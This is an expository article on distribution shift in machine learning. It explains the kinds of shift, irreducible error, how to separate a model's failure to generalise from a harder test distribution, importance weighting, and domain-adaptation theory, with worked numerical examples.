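# Distribution shift and out-of-distribution generalisation: telling a model's limits from a hard test

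## What counts as a shift, and what counts as a hard test

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the data it is later tested or used on. Out-of-distribution generalisation is a model's ability to predict well despite that difference. The subject predates current AI systems. Quiñonero-Candela (2009) collected work on it in the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardise the terminology in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*.

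A model that does worse on new data may have learned a pattern that held only in its training data, in which case a better model or more varied training data would help. But the new data may also be harder for any model, for example because the photographs are blurrier or the people who labelled them made more mistakes. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Its accuracy may fall if it is trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. However, farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely than in others, and densely packed heads are hard to tell apart, so a model trained in North America might struggle there too.

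### Predictions and their errors

In supervised prediction, a model receives an input $x$ (a photograph, a patient's symptoms) and must predict its label $y$ (the species, the diagnosis). A learning algorithm adjusts a function $f$ so that $f(x)$ matches $y$ as often as possible on a set of examples with known labels. We then test $f$ on examples that were not used in training.

Each example is usually treated as a random draw from a probability distribution over pairs $(x, y)$, with training examples drawn from the training distribution $P$ and test examples from the test distribution $Q$. The error of a model $f$ on $P$, written $R_P(f)$, is its expected error on a new example from $P$. When the model predicts categories, this is the probability of a wrong answer, and accuracy is one minus that probability. When it predicts numbers, the error is usually the mean squared difference between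 prediction and truth. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from $P$, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on $Q$.

The label here is a random draw from $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. Some theoretical work assumes that every input has a fixed correct answer. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) derives its error bounds without this assumption, to allow for label noise and for causes that the inputs do not record. The distinction between a shift and a hard test needs the same allowance, because "hard" would cover much less if every input had a fixed answer.

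### Four kinds of change

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

Most of the standard vocabulary comes from asking which factor changes between $P$ and $Q$ and which stays put.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of the inputs (which statisticians call covariates), $p(x)$, with $p(y \mid x)$ fixed. For example, a phone app is trained to name garden birds from pictures taken in summer and is then used in winter. The new pictures are full of snow and bare branches, but the correct label for a picture of a robin is still "robin".

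In *label shift*, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of inputs for each label, stays the same. It suits problems in which the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) describes an infection that prevention makes rarer, while the clinical picture of the people who have it stays the same. In an invented example, half the patients at a clinic have the infection, and a cough occurs in 80% of those patients and 20% of the others. Then 80% of coughing patients have the infection, and the most accurate rule is to diagnose it whenever a patient has a cough. If prevention cuts the infection to one patient in ten, only about 31% of coughing patients have it, and the most accurate rule is never to diagnose it. So $p(y \mid x)$ has changed too, even though coughs are as common as before among patients with the infection and among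 those without it.

*Concept shift* is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, so the same input has a different label or different label probabilities. Strict definitions, like the one in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), also hold $p(x)$ fixed. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drink names in the United States, where the same drink is a "soda" in one state and a "pop" in another. Job titles and diagnostic criteria for mental illness are subject to similar shifts.

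In *subpopulation shift*, every group in the test data also occurs in the training data, but in a different proportion. For example, a speech recogniser might be trained on recordings in which one speaker in fifty is from Glasgow, and then be sold in Glasgow. Koh and colleagues typically judge a model in this setting by how well it does on its worst group. When the test groups do not occur in the training data at all, they call the problem domain generalisation.

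These names overlap. The lecture notes *distribution shift* treat changes across groups or over time as a mostly separate way of classifying shifts, since two groups can differ in their inputs, their labels, or the relation between them. Real shifts are also often mixtures, and unlabelled test data isn't enough to identify which kind has occurred. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) illustrates this using models that predict which customers will leave a company. Importance weighting, a standard way to estimate accuracy on new data, gives extra weight to labelled examples that resemble the new inputs, which is valid under covariate shift. It gave good estimates when the customer population changed, but worse ones than the baseline when a data pipeline fault fed the model wrong activity figures. Another method, designed for that fault, gave good estimates in that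 case but bad ones when customers' behaviour changed.

### Error that no model can remove

Nobody who knows only whether a patient coughs can be right about more than 80% of the coughing patients in the original clinic. The error of the best possible predictor, given the available inputs, is the irreducible error or Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, define it as the infimum of the error over all classifiers, that is, the lowest level that error can reach or approach. With two classes it has a simple form. Writing $\eta(x)$ for the probability of class 1 given $x$,

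$$R^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\eta(x),\, 1 - \eta(x)\}\big].$$

For each input, the best predictor picks the more likely class, so its error rate on that input is the probability of the other class. The clinic has an irreducible error of 20% before the prevention campaign and 10% after it. For numerical predictions under squared error, the corresponding quantity is the average variance of $y$ given $x$.

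Irreducible error is zero when the classes never overlap. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) expect it to be low for ordinary images, citing a test error of 0.21% on a standard set of handwritten digits. They expect it to be higher for medical images, where even specialists disagree about the right label. Irreducible error also depends on what counts as the input. Recording patients' temperatures as well as their coughs may lower it, even though the patients are the same, and shrinking a photograph may raise it.

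*Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) notes that estimating Bayes error from finite data is inherently difficult, and that researchers have been trying since the 1970s. One approach asks many people to label each item and treats their disagreement as uncertainty in the label. Ishida and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which they merged into two. They concluded that the best image classifiers had reached the Bayes error or were about to. Ushio and colleagues are more sceptical, because the estimate was higher than the 0.05% error that one such classifier had actually achieved. They blame the labelling procedure. The original labels were in effect assigned before the pictures were shrunk, but the people whose disagreement went into the estimate saw only the shrunken versions, so their uncertainty reflected a harder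 task.

In practice, then, researchers mostly fall back on a substitute, which is to train a model on examples from $Q$ and see how much error remains. That remainder is what *intrinsic difficulty* means here, and it is always relative to a kind of model and an amount of data. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, explain the relativity with encrypted text. Encrypt a set of film reviews, and in Shannon's sense of information they carry as much as before about whether the reviewer liked the film. An ordinary language model can no longer get at it. So they measure the information that a given family $\mathcal{V}$ of models can use, in bits, as the reduction in the family's best achievable uncertainty about the label once it has the input:

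$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

A dataset is harder for a model family when it contains less information that the family can use. By this measure, two datasets for the same task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, differed clearly in difficulty for the language model BERT.

### Splitting the drop in two

Let $f_P$ be a model trained on $P$, and let $f_M$ be a model of the same kind trained with some examples from $Q$ added. Then

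$$R_Q(f_P) - R_P(f_P) = \underbrace{[R_Q(f_P) - R_Q(f_M)]}_{\text{shift part}} + \underbrace{[R_Q(f_M) - R_P(f_P)]}_{\text{difficulty part}}.$$

The left side is the observed rise in error. The shift part is the portion that disappears when training includes examples from $Q$, and the difficulty part is the portion that remains. Testing $f_M$ on the rest of $Q$ is the mixed-training comparison. Koh and colleagues call it "mixed-to-test" and use it as one of several reference settings.

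The equation holds for any $f_M$, even a useless one, because $R_Q(f_M)$ appears once with each sign and cancels. The split is informative if $f_M$ does about as well on $Q$ as a model can. It may do worse than that, but it can't do better, because irreducible error is the infimum over every possible predictor, including $f_M$, so $R_Q(f_M) \ge R^*_Q$. If $f_M$ reaches 3% error, the irreducible error on $Q$ is at most 3%, however crude the training was, but if $f_M$ is stuck at 30%, the irreducible error could be anything from zero to 30%. These bounds apply to the population error, which is the average over endless fresh draws. The error measured on a few hundred test items can fall below the irreducible error by luck.

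The difficulty part is a difference between two such numbers, and $R_P(f_P)$ overstates the irreducible error on $P$ for the same reason. If $f_P$ does much worse on $P$ than is possible, the difficulty part can be smaller than the true gap in irreducible error.

In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) arrived at nearly the same equation for language tasks, with a model trained only on the new domain in place of $f_M$. In their example, a model scores 90 on the domain it was trained on and 75 on each of two new ones. A model trained on the first new domain would score 80 there, so of the 15 points lost, 10 come from a harder domain and 5 from the shift. A model trained on the second would score only 70 there, 5 points below the original model, so it is hard to call the original model's 15-point drop on that domain a failure to generalise.

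The parts can have opposite signs, so quoting them as percentages without checking their signs is risky. In the clinic example, the rule "diagnose infection if there is a cough" errs on 20% of patients both before and after the prevention campaign, so monitoring its accuracy would reveal no change. But the best rule after the campaign errs on only 10%. With that rule as $f_M$, the shift part is plus 10 points and the difficulty part is minus 10. Calderon and colleagues found many shifts in which an easier test hid a loss of this sort.

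Across more than 14,000 domain shifts, 21 models and seven tasks, a large observed drop often went with a harder domain. For fine-tuned models on the sentence-inference task, the difference between the source and native models' home scores accounted for 83% of the variation in the observed drop, but only 6% of the variation in the drop measured against the native model. Some of the first correlation is built in, because the source model's home score is used to calculate both quantities. But the native model's score is used in both quantities in the second comparison, and there the correlation nearly vanishes, so the contrast looks real. Differences in domain difficulty explained much less of the variation when the task was to find the opinion expressed about each aspect of a product. On that task, one large model averaged 73 on its home domains and 49 on other domains.

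The raw gap is still commonly used. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), on training language models for deductive reasoning, defines the generalisation gap as ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, where the OOD problems are harder by design. The models' accuracy also fell with difficulty in tests without task-specific training, so some of the gap probably reflects the harder problems rather than a failure to transfer what the training taught.

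Another way to divide the drop is by which factor of the distribution changed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in performance into a covariate-shift term and a term for the change in $p(y \mid x)$. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use three terms: more frequent hard examples of a familiar sort, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in training. Neither scheme maps neatly onto the shift part and the difficulty part, because a change in $p(x)$ can contribute to either. If the inputs shift towards blurry photographs that the model already handles as well as possible, the drop is entirely due to difficulty, whereas the drop from a shift towards clear photographs of an unfamiliar kind may vanish entirely with retraining.

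### A straight line fitted to a curve

A problem with one input and no noise can illustrate the whole procedure. Let $y = x^2$, with $x$ uniform between 0 and 1 under $P$ and between 1 and 2 under $Q$. The model is a straight line, chosen to minimise mean squared error. Data are unlimited, so there is no sampling error.

The line that best fits $y = x^2$ on $[0,1]$ is $x - 1/6$, with a mean squared error of $1/180$, or 0.0056. Extended to $[1,2]$, the line falls further and further below the curve, and its error is 1.339, about 240 times as large. A new line fitted to $[1,2]$ has an error of 0.0056 again, because the parabola bends equally everywhere and the best line misses it by the same amount on any interval of the same length. The test region is therefore no harder to fit, and the entire rise of 1.333 comes from the shift.

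Mixed training gives a slightly different answer, because a single line fitted to both intervals, with equal weight on each, has to approximate a longer stretch of the curve.

| Training data | Best line | Error on [0,1] | Error on [1,2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0,1] only | $x - 1/6$ | 0.0056 | 1.339 |
| [1,2] only | $3x - 13/6$ | 1.339 | 0.0056 |
| Half from each | $2x - 2/3$ | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Nine tenths from [0,1], one tenth from [1,2] | $1.62x - 0.44$ | 0.039 | 0.285 |

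With equal weights, the shift part is $1.339 - 0.089 = 1.250$ and the difficulty part is $0.089 - 0.0056 = 0.083$, so the comparison attributes 6% of the drop to a difficulty that does not exist. If only a tenth of the training data come from $[1,2]$, this share rises to 21%.

If we replace the line with a quadratic and fit it on $[0,1]$ alone, it recovers $x^2$ exactly, so its error is zero on both intervals and there is no drop to explain. If we then add random noise with a variance of 0.5 to the values of $y$ on $[1,2]$, the quadratic's error there rises to 0.5 however it is trained, and that whole increase belongs to the difficulty part.

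### Where the comparison misleads

The most common problem is that one model has to fit two distributions, as with the line fitted to both intervals. Koh and colleagues accept this, partly because it is useful to know whether a single model can fit both. A more flexible model often fixes the problem, as the quadratic does, but it cannot do so under concept shift. If the same bottle is a "soda" in half the training data and a "pop" in the other half, and the input does not include the state, then even a perfect learner will be wrong half the time in a state where everybody says "pop". A model trained in that state alone would make no mistakes. Label shift can cause a similar problem. In an equal mix of patients from before and after the prevention campaign, 30% have the infection, which is still enough to make "diagnose if there is a cough" the best rule. So $f_M$ equals $f_P$, the shift part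 is zero, and the comparison does not show the improvement that was available. The rule would change only if the newer patients made up more than three quarters of the mixture.

Proportions matter for ordinary neural networks too. In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) kept the number of examples from a target distribution fixed and added increasing numbers from another. Sometimes error on the target first fell and then rose. For example, when the task was telling birds from cats, training with twenty pictures rotated by 60 degrees for every upright one gave a worse result than training with fewer rotated pictures. They explain that extra examples make the fitted model more stable but also pull it towards the wrong answer, and past some point the second effect is larger. When the two distributions differed less, extra data only helped. They could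 prevent the harm by weighting the two sources differently in training, which requires knowing where each example came from, as the researcher does in a mixed-training comparison.

Adding too few examples from $Q$ creates the same bias as giving them a small share of the training data, which makes the test look harder than it is. Examples from $Q$ are usually scarce, and any used for training can't be used for testing. Koh and colleagues generally replace training examples instead of adding to them, so that $f_M$ does not benefit just from having a larger training set. It also matters which classes the examples from $Q$ cover. *Target Domain Data induces Negative Transfer in Mixed Domain Training* (2023) reports cases where adding target-domain images of some classes lowered accuracy on the target domain's other classes to below what unrelated extra data would have given.

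Near-duplicates have the opposite effect, making the shift part look too large. The examples from $Q$ have to be split into training and test sets for $f_M$, and if close copies end up in both, $f_M$ can score well by memory. The measured error can even fall below the irreducible error, since the test items are no longer fresh draws. Such leaks are common in published data. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection for classifying time series, and found 41 in which the test set is not independent of the training set. In one of them, 67 of the 180 test series are identical to a training series. Another 24 of the 41 have a subtler fault. In one, recordings of hand movements from the same five people appear in both sets, although the task is to recognise the movements of people outside the training data. *Data Leakage and Redundancy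 in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) counted 2,491 inactive molecules shared between the training and validation sets of a drug-discovery benchmark, and hundreds of pairs of close chemical relatives. Splitting by person or by family of molecules is the obvious precaution, at least when the question is about new people or new molecules.

Whether a shift is severe can depend entirely on the model family. Moving from $[0,1]$ to $[1,2]$ is a severe shift for straight lines but has no effect on quadratics. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a task is at least as easy for a larger family as for a smaller one contained in it, provided both can represent the label frequencies. This applies to the best model in each family, which training on finite data may not find. An estimate of difficulty from an old architecture is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a property of the data.

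Finally, the comparison doesn't show why error remains. If $f_M$ still gets 15% of $Q$ wrong, the labels may be noisy, the inputs may lack information needed to determine the answer, or the model may be too weak. Telling these causes apart requires having experts relabel a sample, recording more about each case, or trying a stronger model. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the items hardest for BERT in two language datasets had the wrong label. The test itself can also be faulty. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) trained AI agents on variants of 20 task families from Claw-Eval, a benchmark with 199 text-only tasks, and tested them on the other 179 tasks as well. An appreciable fraction of the benchmark's tasks turned out to be infeasible or impossible to grade reliably, some because the evidence was outdated or inaccessible, others because the grading program rejected correct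 answers. Such faults don't always count towards the difficulty part. An agent trained on tasks whose grader rejects some correct answers may learn what the grader accepts, and its improvement then counts towards the shift part, as if the original agent had failed to generalise.

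## Why predictors fail on data unlike their training data

A quadratic fitted to part of a parabola stays accurate on the rest of it, but a straight line does not. A family of models is correctly specified if one of its members gives the true $p(y \mid x)$, and misspecified otherwise. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the training labels most probable. Shimodaira (2000) showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that, with enough data, this method is optimal under covariate shift if the family is correctly specified.

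Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, derives the main step in a few lines. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters. For every input $x$ and every other choice $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \ge 0.$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. So the true parameters are at least as good as any others at each input, and therefore under any distribution of inputs.

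The amount of data needed depends on the shift. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems, the excess loss on $Q$ falls roughly as $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_Q \mathcal{I}_P^{-1})/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The matrices $\mathcal{I}_P$ and $\mathcal{I}_Q$ (the Fisher information) measure how precisely the parameters can be estimated from an example from each distribution. No algorithm can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. For example, if $y = ax$ plus noise of variance 1, with training inputs spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and test inputs over $[1,2]$, an error in the slope $a$ matters more on the test inputs because $x$ is larger. The average of $x^2$ is 1/3 in the training range and 7/3 in the test range, so the excess squared error is seven times as large on the test inputs.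 With 1,000 training examples, it is about 0.007 instead of 0.001, compared with an irreducible error of 1.

A misspecified model must be wrong on some inputs, and training tends to concentrate its errors where training inputs are rare. If those inputs become common at test time, the model's error rises, and more training data from $P$ will not reduce it.

### Reweighting the training examples

The classical remedy for misspecification is to make the training data resemble the test data by giving each example a weight. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the densities of the inputs under $P$ and $Q$. As Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, explain, weighting by the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ turns an average over one distribution into an average over the other. Under covariate shift, for any loss $\ell$,

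$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

A model that minimises the weighted training loss is therefore aiming at the right target. The price is variance. Suppose the bird-naming app has 1,000 training pictures, 990 from summer and 10 from winter, and people will use it equally in both seasons. Each summer picture gets a weight of $0.5/0.99 \approx 0.5$ and each winter picture a weight of $0.5/0.01 = 50$, so ten pictures carry half of the total weight. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

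$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally stable average. Here it is about 40. If only one of the 1,000 pictures were from winter, it would be about 4. With no winter pictures at all, the ratio has a zero in the denominator, and no weighting of summer pictures can supply the missing information.

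Weighting therefore has drawbacks even when the ratio is known, and the ratio usually has to be estimated. Shimodaira found that the best weighting at moderate sample sizes lies between no weighting and the full ratio, and proposed an information criterion for choosing it. For correctly specified models, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* proves that unweighted training needs fewer examples.

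Large neural networks have a different problem. Weights affect a straight-line fit because reducing the error on some examples increases it on others, but a large network can often classify every training example correctly, which removes that trade-off. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training pictures of each, and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network predicted "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data no clear relation remained. They found the same pattern in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases.

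Their explanation draws on a result for linear classifiers. When a line can separate the two classes perfectly, continued training on the standard loss turns it towards the separator with the widest margin, which depends only on where the points lie and not on their importance weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. The weights do sometimes keep some influence. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters restored part of it, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. De Silva and colleagues also found that the relative weight of two data sources affected the test error of deep networks, perhaps because the training loss gets close to zero without reaching it. Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by class and not by input, so their experiments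 bear most directly on label shift, but the argument that a model which fits every training example has no errors to trade off applies to covariate shift too.

### A bound on the test error

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped that assumption and asked how bad the error on $Q$ can get for a classifier chosen using data from $P$. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the family of two-class classifiers under consideration. Leaving out a term for finite samples, they proved that every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

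$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P, Q) + \lambda.$$

The first term is the ordinary in-distribution error. The second is half of a divergence between the two sets of inputs. To compute it, take any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, find how often they disagree on inputs from $P$ and how often on inputs from $Q$, and note the difference. Half the divergence is the largest such difference over all pairs. This involves no labels, and it ignores any change in the inputs that the family cannot detect. The last term is the least combined error that any single classifier in the family achieves on the two distributions:

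$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big[R_P(h) + R_Q(h)\big].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains this minimum, and let $D_P(h, h^*)$ and $D_Q(h, h^*)$ be the rates at which $h$ disagrees with it on $P$ and $Q$. If $h$ is wrong about an example, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_Q(h) \le R_Q(h^*) + D_Q(h, h^*)$. The two disagreement rates differ by at most half the divergence. On $P$, two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $D_P(h, h^*) \le R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$. Adding these three inequalities gives the bound.

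The bound is more useful for identifying what affects error on new data than for predicting how large that error will be. Ben-David and colleagues tested the ideas behind it on Amazon reviews, which a linear classifier had to sort into positive and negative. They estimated the distance between product categories by training a second classifier to tell which category a review came from. When two categories were easier to tell apart, a classifier trained on one tended to lose more accuracy on the other. But for moves from books or DVDs to clothing, the distance alone came to more than 1/2, so the bound on the error rate was higher than the error rate of random guessing.

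### What lambda has to do with mixed training

Minimising the average error on an equal mixture of $P$ and $Q$ is the same as minimising $R_P(h) + R_Q(h)$. The classifier that attains $\lambda$ is therefore the ideal result of mixed training with equal weights. A real mixed-trained model $f_M$ from the same family can only match it or do worse, so

$$R_P(f_M) + R_Q(f_M) \ge \lambda.$$

Adding the two errors of a model trained on mixed data therefore gives an upper estimate of $\lambda$, subject to sampling error.

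The difficulty part of an accuracy drop uses only the error on $Q$, while $\lambda$ combines the errors on $P$ and $Q$. A small $\lambda$ means the test is not hard for that family of classifiers, because a classifier with a combined error of 3% has an error of at most 3% on $Q$ alone. A large $\lambda$ may mean that $Q$ is hard, that $P$ is hard, or that the two conflict. In the "soda" and "pop" example, $\lambda$ is 1 even though each state is trivially easy by itself.

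Ben-David and colleagues note that estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the test distribution, and that anyone with enough of these labels would not need to adapt a classifier trained on other data. They assumed $\lambda$ was negligible for the reviews because people praise books and kitchenware in much the same words. Someone diagnosing a drop in performance after it has happened can more easily estimate $\lambda$, because they already have a labelled test set.

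### When extra data from another distribution helps

The same paper extends the bound to training on both sources, with weight $\alpha$ on the error for $Q$ and $1 - \alpha$ on the error for $P$. With 1,600 word features and a divergence typical of the reviews, the weight that minimises the bound reaches 1 at about 3,130 examples from $Q$. Beyond that point, the bound is lowest when training ignores the data from $P$, even if there is an infinite amount of it.

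The bound misses the fall and rise in error that De Silva and colleagues found when they pooled the two sources without weights. In their simplest example, each of two classes follows a bell curve with standard deviation 10, centred on $-5$ and $5$, and the best dividing line is at zero. In the second distribution everything sits $\Delta$ units to the right. With $n$ examples from the target and $m$ from the other distribution, the learner puts the line halfway between the two class averages, and its mean squared distance from the right place is

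$$\frac{100}{n+m} + \left(\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}\right)^2.$$

The first term is variance, which falls as $m$ grows, and the second is squared bias, which rises. For $n = 100$ and $\Delta = 1.6$ the formula gives these values:

| Examples from the other distribution | Variance | Squared bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.14 |
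| 1,000 | 0.09 | 2.12 | 2.21 |

Out-of-distribution examples therefore help when there are 25 of them but hurt when there are 100. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues, computed for the same problem, was far too loose to be useful and did not reproduce the dip in error.

Image classifiers gave similar curves when the target was photographs and the extra data were sketches, with error falling at first and then rising as sketches were added. By contrast, adding ImageNet pictures to a CIFAR-10 training set reduced error steadily, though more slowly than extra CIFAR-10 pictures would have. The initial benefit shrank or vanished as the number of target examples grew, perhaps because less variance was left to remove. Data augmentation, pre-training and careful tuning lowered the overall error but did not stop it from rising as the extra data accumulated. A model trained on $Q$ alone is therefore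 a useful check on a mixed-training comparison when there are enough examples to train one.

### Learning without labels from the test distribution

Often only unlabelled inputs are available from $Q$. Using them together with labelled data from $P$ is called unsupervised domain adaptation, and there are firm limits on what it can guarantee. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) considered three assumptions that researchers had used to justify it: covariate shift, a small divergence between the input distributions, and a small $\lambda$. The last two together are enough, as the bound implies, but covariate shift cannot replace either of them.

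One of their examples places the training inputs at the odd multiples of a small number and the test inputs at the even multiples. Every training point has the label 0 and every test point the label 1. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both sets, so none has conflicting labels. The divergence is tiny for classifiers that split the line at a threshold, because the two sets of points are interleaved. Yet a threshold fitted to the training points gets nearly all the test points wrong. The example is contrived, but the same problem arises with most real data. Two photographs are almost never identical, so assuming that identical inputs have identical labels rarely helps to label a new one. One also needs to assume that *similar* inputs have similar labels, for some suitable definition of similarity.

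The theorems hold for every learning algorithm and every sample size. Their proofs describe two worlds that differ only in the labels of the test points. The learner gets the same data in both, so it must make the same predictions, and each prediction that is right in one world is wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so in at least one of them it does no better than a coin toss.

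Importance weighting has the same problem. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and labelled 1, except those between 0.7 and 0.9, which are labelled 0. All the test inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, which misclassifies the last tenth of the training data. With weights, only that last tenth counts, and the threshold moves up to 1. Weighting cuts the test error from 100% to nearly zero if the test labels are 1, as covariate shift implies, but does the reverse if they are 0. Only a labelled test example can show which case holds.

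### Why matching the features is not enough

A popular approach to domain adaptation is based on the bound. If a network learns an internal representation in which inputs from $P$ and $Q$ look alike, the divergence term disappears, and if it also classifies the training data well, the first term is small. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that matching the inputs in this way can make the remaining term, $\lambda$, large, although people had tended to assume it was small.

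In their counterexample, training inputs are uniform on $(-1, 0)$ and are labelled 1 if they are above $-1/2$. Test inputs are uniform on $(1, 2)$ and are labelled 1 if they are below $3/2$. The rule "answer 1 between $-1/2$ and $3/2$" is perfect on both, so $\lambda = 0$. Adding 1 to every training input and subtracting 1 from every test input makes both sets uniform on $(0, 1)$, so they match exactly. But the training points labelled 1 are now in the upper half and the test points labelled 1 are in the lower half. Any classifier that uses only the transformed inputs is right about a given value in one distribution and wrong about it in the other. Its two errors therefore add up to 1, so $\lambda$ has gone from 0 to 1, and any reduction in training error raises the test error by the same amount. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe another case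 in which matching leads to worse-than-random guessing, although plain training on $P$ would have generalised.

Matching is also bound to cause errors when the label frequencies differ. The clinic's patients had an infection rate of 50% before the prevention campaign and 10% after it. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, any classifier that uses only those features must diagnose the same fraction of each group as infected. Whatever that fraction is, the classifier's error rates on the two groups add up to at least 40 percentage points, the difference between the infection rates. Zhao and colleagues proved a more general lower bound that also covers imperfect matching, but it is only about 7 points here.

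They then trained a widely used matching method on three collections of handwritten or photographed digits. Accuracy on the target collection rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The digits occur with different frequencies in the three collections, so the decline fits the theory.

### Predictors that tie on the training distribution

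Although the theory so far treats the learned classifier as if the training data determined it, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) observe in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that they often don't. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on new data from $P$. Similarly, a system with more unknowns than equations has many solutions, and nothing in the equations favours one of them. Which predictor the procedure returns may depend on the random numbers that initialise the network, and the possible predictors can behave very differently on $Q$.

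D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call structural failure, where the most accurate predictor on $P$ is the wrong one for $Q$. One model for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors drew around lesions they suspected were cancerous. The marks reflect the doctors' judgement, which may use information that is not in the photograph, so a model that ignores them is less accurate on $P$. But the marks will be missing when the model is used to help make that judgement. In an underspecified problem, a predictor that also works on $Q$ would be just as accurate on $P$, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

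Retraining can help distinguish structural failure from underspecification. Under structural failure, identically trained models should fail in the same way. Under underspecification, they should have similar ID accuracy but varied results on shifted data. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and found such variation in every field. The shift part calculated from one run of $f_P$ can therefore depend a good deal on chance, and several runs are needed to find its typical size. Training on a mix of $P$ and $Q$ can also help distinguish the two causes. If several predictors do equally well on $P$, a few examples from $Q$ may be enough to select one that also works on $Q$, without reducing accuracy on $P$. A model that has to stop using the ink marks, however, will usually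 lose some accuracy on $P$.

### Predictors that depend on few features

If several rules fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must explain why models so often generalise. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) illustrates the puzzle with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which the top-left pixel is always red. Nobody expects the network to start calling cats dogs when that pixel is yellow, yet the rule "give the right answer if the pixel is red and the wrong one if it is yellow" fits the training data perfectly. The Ben-David bound does not explain why the network generalises, because a family that can express both this rule and the correct one can also detect the change of colour, so the divergence takes its maximum value.

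Their answer is a version of Occam's razor. The sensible rule depends on fewer features of the input than the perverse one does. Suppose that the true rule $f$ uses at most $k$ of $n$ features, and consider only classifiers $h$ that also use at most $k$. The number of training examples needed for an error of at most $\epsilon$ is then, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{d + k \log n}{\epsilon},$$

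where $d$ measures how complex the rules are once the features have been chosen (their VC dimension). With high probability, every such $h$ that fits the training data has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on $P$, and also on any $Q$ in which the features used by $f$ or $h$ have the same joint distribution as in $P$. All the other features may change arbitrarily. Searching through many irrelevant features is cheap, since going from a thousand to a million only doubles $\log n$. The paper extends the result to rules that depend on a few combinations of features, so that it does not hinge on how the data happen to be encoded.

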